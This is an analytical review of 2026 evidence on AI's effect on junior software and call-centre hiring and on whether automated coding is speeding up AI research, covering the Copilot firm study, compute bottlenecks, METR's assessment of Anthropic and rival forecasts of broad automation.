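AI may not be the main cause of the fall in entry-level hiring, because US interest rates rose steeply from March 2022 and technology companies had hired heavily during the pandemic. *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) argues that interest rates affect employment overall but do not explain well why entry-level hiring fell so much more than other hiring. The gap also kept widening long after rates peaked. Young workers in jobs exposed to AI had already returned to roughly their pre-pandemic position by November 2022, so the later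 decline was more than a correction for over-hiring.

These replies are reasonable but not conclusive. The gap shrinks when the researchers account for education, and SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, puts the unemployment rate for all new graduates at 5.6% in early 2026, up 1.6 percentage points in three years. The gap is also larger in ADP's data than in national surveys. With the fullest set of controls, the decline becomes statistically significant only in 2024, and the Stanford Digital Economy Lab thinks earlier declines probably had other causes.

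Other researchers disagree about how much of the remaining change is due to AI. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) lists several of their studies. Peter John Lambert and Yannick Schindler found that exposure to remote work could account for the drop in junior hiring. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found the same age pattern in Denmark, but it was unrelated to whether a firm encouraged its staff to use AI. Across all ages, the differences are small. Employment in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI has grown by 1.1% a year since ChatGPT's release, compared with 2.0% in the least exposed fifth.

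### What firms did after buying Copilot

*AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (Raymond and Dillon, 2026) studies 5,414 firms that together employ 38% of US programmers. Studying firms gets closer to cause and effect than comparing occupations, which cannot show whether the firms that stopped hiring juniors were the ones using AI. Lindsey Raymond works at MIT, and Eleanor Dillon works at Microsoft Research. Microsoft owns GitHub.

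All the firms already managed their code on GitHub when it launched Copilot for large companies in January 2023. Firms whose GitHub contracts were scheduled for an early review tended to adopt Copilot early, because the review already brought together the lawyers, security staff and budget holders involved in buying new software. The firms had set the review dates before Copilot was on sale, so the dates should be unrelated to how many programmers each firm wanted.

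A year after its review, a firm was about 20 percentage points more likely to have Copilot than a firm still waiting for its review. Average technical hiring fell from about 55 people a quarter to 51. But the review had changed the decision of only about one firm in five, so the effect on those firms must have been several times larger. Raymond and Dillon estimate that technical hiring at those firms fell 29%, from 55 people a quarter to 39. The firms' hiring of junior software engineers fell by roughly 40%, while their hiring of experienced ones held steady.

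The number of people leaving did not change, and neither did total technical headcount. Sixteen fewer hires a quarter barely affect headcount at a firm with 8,000 employees. The firms became more selective about experienced engineers, and new hires at that level had about 1.3 more years of experience than earlier ones.

This design accounts for the rival explanations better than the payroll study does, because firms with early and late reviews faced the same interest rates at the same time. Ordinary budget cycles are also an unlikely cause, because contract reviews held before Copilot's launch had no effect on technical hiring, and those held after it had no effect on the hiring of accountants and other non-technical professionals.

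The study also confirms that much of the slump had nothing to do with Copilot. Technical hiring began falling in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release and ten months before firms could buy Copilot. Between January 2022 and December 2024, monthly hiring at firms that never adopted Copilot fell from 2.7% of staff to 1.8%. Raymond and Dillon attribute at least half of the post-2022 drop in technical hiring to the wider economy.

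Their data also help explain why other studies conflict. If they only compare adopters with non-adopters before and after ChatGPT, adopters' technical hiring falls by 10.1% and their technical headcount rises by 6.7%. Both results come from a hiring spree in 2021, which made later hiring look low and later headcount look high. A researcher could therefore argue that AI destroys jobs or that it creates them, depending on which measure they used.

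The study ends in June 2025, before most large firms had coding agents, so the effect of current tools could be much larger. It also follows individual firms, and the juniors they turned away may have found work elsewhere. Anthropic's own labour-market analysis, as Bhati summarises it, agrees with the other two studies. It found no clear rise in unemployment in highly exposed occupations by early 2026, but hiring of 22- to 25-year-olds into these occupations was about 14% lower than it would otherwise have been.

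Overall demand for developers seems to be recovering. Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site Indeed, found that software's share of all job postings rose between January 2025 and June 2026 in most large rich economies, though not in Germany or France. Software's share can rise even while software postings fall, if other postings fall faster, but the increase makes it unlikely that employers are cutting back on software engineers before other workers.

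### Have call centres been hit harder?

Call centres are a good test of whether software jobs are changing first, because chatbots can do much of the work and companies had an obvious reason to try them. Global headcount is 5.3% below its December 2023 peak, according to Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (October 2026). It has fallen year on year for eight quarters in a row, after 62 quarters with no such fall, and the latest drop was the steepest.

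The decline began in high-income countries. In middle-income countries, call-centre employment moved in step with other office work until ChatGPT's release. Since then, it has stalled or fallen while other office work has grown. A general slowdown would probably have hurt both. Only 10.8% of call-centre workers who change jobs move into technical support, customer success, or software and data, where median pay is 7% to 13% higher. Half go to other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less money.

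The Philippines is a large exception. Its contact centres and related outsourcing firms added about 60,000 workers in 2025, bringing the total to 1.68 million, according to industry figures in The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026). Companies may be moving work there while cutting it in richer countries. Revelio Labs could also be undercounting the growth, because it relies mainly on LinkedIn profiles, which best cover technical workers in North America and Europe.

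Whether call centres or software have been hit harder depends on which software jobs are counted. Young US workers have lost ground in both fields. Total call-centre employment has fallen, while the firms in the Copilot study kept as many technical staff as before. But *Who Will Become the Next Senior?* (Yu and Moon, 2026) cites a 27.5% fall in employment in the narrow US category of "programmers" between 2023 and 2025. That is a far bigger drop than in call centres, although some of these people may have become "developers". So coding jobs may well have been hit first and hardest, while software engineering as a whole has not. The evidence that AI is responsible is better for software, because nobody has yet done the equivalent of the Copilot study for call centres.

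### Does cheap code leave the rest of the job alone?

Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, think the difference between coding and the whole job will last. They describe software development and much other office work as a sandwich of deciding what to do, doing it and delivering the result. AI shrinks the middle layer, but they argue that better models alone will not automate the outer two. Since AI is furthest along in software, which has very few regulatory barriers, they expect most other professions to have even more protection.

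Their main evidence is that layoffs attributed to AI usually turn out to have other causes. When the payments company Block cut 4,000 jobs in February 2026, its founder credited AI, but the company had more than tripled its workforce during the pandemic and was under financial pressure. Since March 2025, New York has asked companies to tick a box if AI contributed to a mass layoff. By late May 2026, only Nespresso had done so, for 46 of about 25,000 laid-off workers. In a survey of over 1,000 executives, 21% reported large cuts in anticipation of AI, while only 2% reported large cuts because of AI they had already put to use.

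This is good evidence against a wave of AI layoffs, but weak evidence that demand for engineers will hold up. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that AI acts through slower hiring, which layoff notices don't record. The hiring data fit their sandwich model fairly well. Copilot reduced the hiring of juniors in the roles with the most coding, but not of experienced engineers, and the share of junior technical recruits going into code-heavy roles fell from 72% to 52%. However, a 40% cut in junior hiring is a big change to an occupation, even if nobody loses a job.

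Managers surveyed at 1,435 German firms in manufacturing and the information economy expected AI to reduce the hiring of experienced staff, though by less than junior hiring. Rost and Stephany (2026), who report the survey in *Will AI Replace Juniors?*, had predicted that managers would expect an increase. They asked each manager to imagine a lasting need for extra capacity, and randomly described the work either as standardised or as requiring judgement and knowledge of the context. Managers given the second description were less willing to use AI instead of hiring a junior, by 0.54 points on a five-point scale, which supports the idea that decisions are harder to hand over to AI.

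Neither of the outer layers Narayanan and Kapoor describe looks permanently closed to AI, since agents are already moving into them. Bhati describes an emerging way of working in which agents draft specifications, write and run tests, check releases, sort through alerts and repair faults, while people approve designs and anything that goes live. OpenAI's researchers had their best results with agents on monitoring, which is operations work, and METR's rating of AI-designed evaluations has improved within a year.

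For now, though, delivery seems to be the bottleneck. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (Farrag, 2026) reviews 67 sources and cites data from more than 10,000 developers. In those data, merged code changes rose 98% and review time rose 91%, but organisations delivered software no faster. Reviewing code is mostly reading and testing, so better models could plausibly clear that backlog. But a company can decide to keep a person responsible for releases however good the models become.

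Companies that want such people in ten years will also have to train them. Yu and Moon interviewed six senior engineers in South Korea and eight students or recent graduates hoping to become engineers. They concluded that small bug fixes and routine features, which once taught beginners the trade, now go to seniors working with AI. The study cannot show how common this is, because it covered only 14 people, recruited through the researchers' own networks. If it is common, fewer juniors will learn to decide and deliver, and employers will have a stronger reason to automate those layers too.

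## Would automated coding speed up AI progress, or will broad automation matter more?

AI companies write a lot of code to build their next models, so automating coding could speed up their research. A researcher with ten ideas may test only three because each test takes days to program. If AI does the programming in an afternoon, the researcher can test all ten, find more improvements and help train a better model sooner. That model writes better code, and it may also be better at deciding which ideas are worth testing. Once AI does both jobs well, it can continue the research without waiting for people.

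*AI 2027* starts this chain with coding. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a similar argument in his 2024 essays *Situational Awareness*, but started from an AI that could do an AI researcher's whole job. He thought huge numbers of copies could make a decade of algorithmic progress in a year. He argued that companies would only need to automate AI research, not every job, and that this research happens almost entirely on computers.

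*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides AI R&D into choosing ideas, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results. Coding belongs mainly to designing experiments. Early evidence suggests that AI can also help choose ideas. In one experiment the paper cites, AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would do better on benchmarks, sometimes more accurately than human experts.

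In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company aimed to build an AI research assistant at the level of an intern by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. A month after the first deadline, OpenAI's agents still needed help with about half of the two-to-four-hour tasks that researchers gave them, which may be good enough for an intern but not for a researcher.

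### The compute bottleneck

Faster coding does nothing to shorten the queue for chips. Research needs labour to think of experiments and computing power to run them, and economists often describe such a combination with this formula:

$$\text{speed} = \left[aK^r + (1-a)L^r\right]^{1/r}$$

Here $K$ is the computing power available for experiments, $L$ is research labour (human and AI), and $a$ is the weight on compute. The elasticity of substitution, $1/(1-r)$, measures how easily a company can replace one input with the other. When it is below 1, the gains from adding labour alone eventually hit a ceiling. For example, with $a = 0.5$, $K$ fixed at 1 and an elasticity of 0.5, $r$ is −1 and the formula becomes $2/(1 + 1/L)$, which stays below 2 however large $L$ gets.

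The table shows how much faster research goes when labour grows and compute stays fixed.

| Elasticity | Labour ×2 | Labour ×10 | Labour ×100 | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.3x | 1.8x | 1.98x | 2x |
| 0.71 | 1.4x | 2.4x | 3.9x | 5.7x |
| 1 | 1.4x | 3.2x | 10x | no ceiling |
| 2.58 | 1.5x | 4.6x | 35x | no ceiling |

Doubling labour has almost the same effect in every row, so we can learn very little from a small speed-up about whether there is a ceiling or where it is.

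In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour from spending by OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. If companies can easily substitute one for the other, they should buy much more compute per employee when compute gets cheaper relative to wages. The companies did this, and the estimated elasticity was 2.58. On that estimate, compute would hardly be a bottleneck.

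But ideas for very large models may need testing on models nearly as large, and these tests have become much more expensive. When Whitfill and Wu counted near-frontier experiments instead of raw compute, the elasticity was −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra labour achieves nothing without more experiments.

The two results disagree because the price of compute fell relative to wages while the price of a near-frontier experiment rose. Companies devoted a growing share of their spending to compute throughout. A growing share suggests that an input can replace labour if its price is falling, but that the company can't do without it if its price is rising.

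Neither estimate is reliable. There are only 27 observations, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company's research compute was always a third of its training compute. This amounts to assuming that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed, so they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong. Pricing compute differently also lowered the first estimate to 0.89, just below the critical value of 1.

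Even with an elasticity above 1, progress could slow because ideas get harder to find. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) calculated how strong the feedback would have to be for AI progress to keep accelerating without more people or compute. Each point gained on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, would have to make AI R&D at least 15% more productive. In September, they put the actual gain at around 9% since the launch of coding agents and thought it was growing. They call the calculation rough, and it relies on engineers' reported productivity gains.

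### What METR found at Anthropic

The most direct evidence on whether AI is already speeding up AI R&D is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks reviewing Anthropic's internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, and held about fifteen interviews. They saw benchmark scores for unreleased models but did not try the models themselves.

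Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3x or 3x would not have surprised them. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the benchmarks gave figures from 1.1x to 2.9x.

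When METR included models from all developers, the acceleration was only 1.4x. Bot Mutiny reports that METR considered two explanations: Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. If the earlier scores were too low, part of Anthropic's measured acceleration isn't real. A slow period before late 2025 would also make later progress look faster by comparison.

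METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, although other factors probably played a large part in late 2025. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the explanation. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), one researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now tried far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

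Outsiders cannot check the 80% figure, the most important number here, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic's stated reason, that the evidence could help other developers go faster, is commercially plausible, but the public has to rely on METR's judgement. Anthropic's public statements had been more cautious. In an August report, it said that the speed-up from AI was "not yet by a factor of 2", while METR calculated that one indicator in the private version implied 1.97x.

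### How much faster are the researchers?

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it has probably sped up researchers by much more. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, points out that models also improve because companies train them with more compute. If compute grows at its old rate, algorithms must improve two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. That takes four to nine times as much labour if the elasticity is 1 and the weights are equal (the third row of the table above). Faster research also exhausts the easiest improvements sooner, so Cotra suggests that the uplift now needed is perhaps 10x. Anthropic staff's estimates averaged 12x in informal Slack polls, but METR treated these as very loose evidence.

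Other evidence is consistent with a much smaller uplift. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic reports that its engineers contributed eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years, but says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Kwa (2026), of METR, calculates that the increase implies a researcher uplift of more than 2x if the code is as good and as concise as before. Some of his colleagues disagree. If the uplift were only slightly above 2x, research would be about 1.4 times as fast at an elasticity of 1, and most of the doubling would have to come from something other than AI.

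Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, thinks the missing factor is compute for experiments, which is separate from the training compute that METR ruled out. A company whose researchers can test many more ideas has a strong incentive to buy more chips to test them. In Tadepalli's model, software progress is proportional to labour$^{0.55}$ × compute$^{0.45}$, and counting the extra compute reduces AI's share of the acceleration to below half.

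A software intelligence explosion has to happen on fixed hardware. If Anthropic needed many more chips to go twice as fast, its experience is weaker evidence of how fast it could go without them. This is true even if AI led the company to buy the chips and so deserves credit for the speedup.

### Could the acceleration feed on itself?

In *Updates from METR report*, Tom Davidson (2026) responds to METR's assessment. He now expects companies to fully automate AI R&D much sooner than he previously thought, but he is only moderately more confident that progress would then keep accelerating until it produced superintelligence.

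His reason is that the feedback has three links, and the new evidence strengthens them by different amounts. The first link is from more capable AI to more research labour, and AI has added much more labour than he expected. The second, from labour to research, is the doubtful one. Davidson argues that doubling research speed through labour alone rules out the strongest bottleneck theories, but not a bottleneck that appears later. The formula supports his argument. Doubling research speed takes about 5 times the labour at an elasticity of 0.71, and 4 times at an elasticity of 1. Nobody can measure labour uplift well enough to tell these apart, yet the speedup is capped at 5.7x at the lower elasticity and has no cap at the higher one. The third link, from research effort to better models, looks only slightly stronger to him than before.

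However, his argument against the strongest theories assumes that compute growth did not speed up, which Tadepalli disputes for the compute used in experiments. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. This is evidence against an early ceiling, but Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of the bottlenecks.

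Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project drew a stronger conclusion, estimating that METR's figures imply an AI-driven acceleration of 1.7x, or about 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale (2^0.8 ≈ 1.74). Three months earlier, their most aggressive forecast gave less than a 4% chance of an acceleration that large by November. They all now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. Kokotajlo's previous median was around the end of 2028.

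Their forecast date depends on the method. Extrapolating staff-reported labour uplift gives mid-2028, while extrapolating the recent pace of improvement in research taste gives the summer or autumn of 2027. Keeping only the runs of their full model that match METR's estimate gives February 2027. METR's assessment was the biggest single reason for the change, so the forecast depends heavily on the 2x and 80% figures. If the true acceleration is 1.3x, or half of it comes from extra chips, much of the case for moving the dates disappears.

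### The case for broad automation

Erdil and Barnett set out their opposing view in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025). They start with how little R&D has contributed to growth. Private R&D added about 0.2 percentage points a year to US productivity growth between 1988 and 2022, and private and public R&D together added about 0.4. Labour productivity grew by 1.9% a year, so R&D accounts for roughly a fifth of that growth. About half came from giving workers more capital, and much of the rest from better management, learning on the job and the spread of existing knowledge.

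The US spends about 20 times as much on all labour as on R&D labour. Erdil and Barnett therefore expect AI companies to earn more from automating ordinary work than from automating research, at every stage of AI progress.

They do not expect AI R&D to be an exception. If research effort were the only input, they think a software intelligence explosion would be about as likely as not. But they expect experiments to be a bottleneck, and cite an estimate of 0.7 for the elasticity between labour and capital in US manufacturing. With that value and equal weights, the formula above implies that unlimited labour would speed up research by only about 5x. They use the manufacturing estimate because they had no good one for AI, but factories are a poor guide to AI laboratories.

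Their third argument is that a researcher's whole job takes such a broad range of skills that an AI able to do it could do most other jobs. They list 14 tasks performed by medical scientists and judge that abstract reasoning is enough for only six. The others include handling toxic materials and using electron microscopes. This is persuasive for medicine but much less so for AI research, where the experiments run on computers and require no manual work. An AI researcher still has to manage long projects, work with colleagues and judge which results to trust.

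Cunningham and colleagues show how AI research could accelerate without the rest of the economy. They distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which raise economic output. The feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research requires only the narrow ones. An AI could become very good at making training code run faster, where a machine can measure every improvement, while remaining mediocre at running a sales team. This lead might not last, because the parts of research that are harder to test would eventually limit progress.

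Their model also supports part of Erdil and Barnett's case. Revenue from useful AI pays for more chips and data, so broad automation can ease the shortages that limit automated research.

### Value and order

Erdil and Barnett's main thesis is about where economic value comes from, so it is compatible with coding being automated first. If AI took over all software engineering in 2028 and most other work by 2035, most of the value would still come from the other jobs because there are so many more of them.

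In 2025 Erdil and Barnett founded Mechanize with Tamay Besiroglu to eventually automate all work, but the company began by building training environments for software engineering. In essays that year, including *How to fully automate software engineering*, its founders argued that AI would need much richer and more varied training tasks to learn the whole job, beyond the coding that models already did well. Starting with software makes business sense if coding is the easiest skilled work to train AI to do, even if the largest market is elsewhere.

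But the 2025 article also predicts that AI will take over a large share of ordinary jobs before it can do all of R&D, and that the public will notice several waves of disruption before AI has transformative effects. It argues that automating parts of research, including programming, had brought only marginal gains.

The evidence from 2026 counts against that last point. AI seems to have sped up research at Anthropic considerably, while US payroll data show slower hiring of young people but no widespread displacement of workers. This evidence also suggests that AI can speed up at least one technology without first automating much of the economy, contrary to what Erdil and Barnett expected.

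Their prediction about full automation has not yet failed. According to Bot Mutiny, METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though researchers saw "signs of life". The assessment also doesn't show where most of AI's economic value will come from, because it measured progress on well-specified tasks and not what customers would pay for.

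The two sides may agree that the gap between automating research and automating other office work will be short. Lifland and colleagues give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028, within a year or so of the superhuman AI researcher. They expect a short gap because automated researchers would quickly build more capable systems. Erdil and Barnett expect one because the first AI able to do the whole research job would already have most of the skills other jobs require. The difference matters if compute bottlenecks are severe, because automated researchers might then take years to build an AI that can do everyone else's work, unless they could already do most of it themselves.
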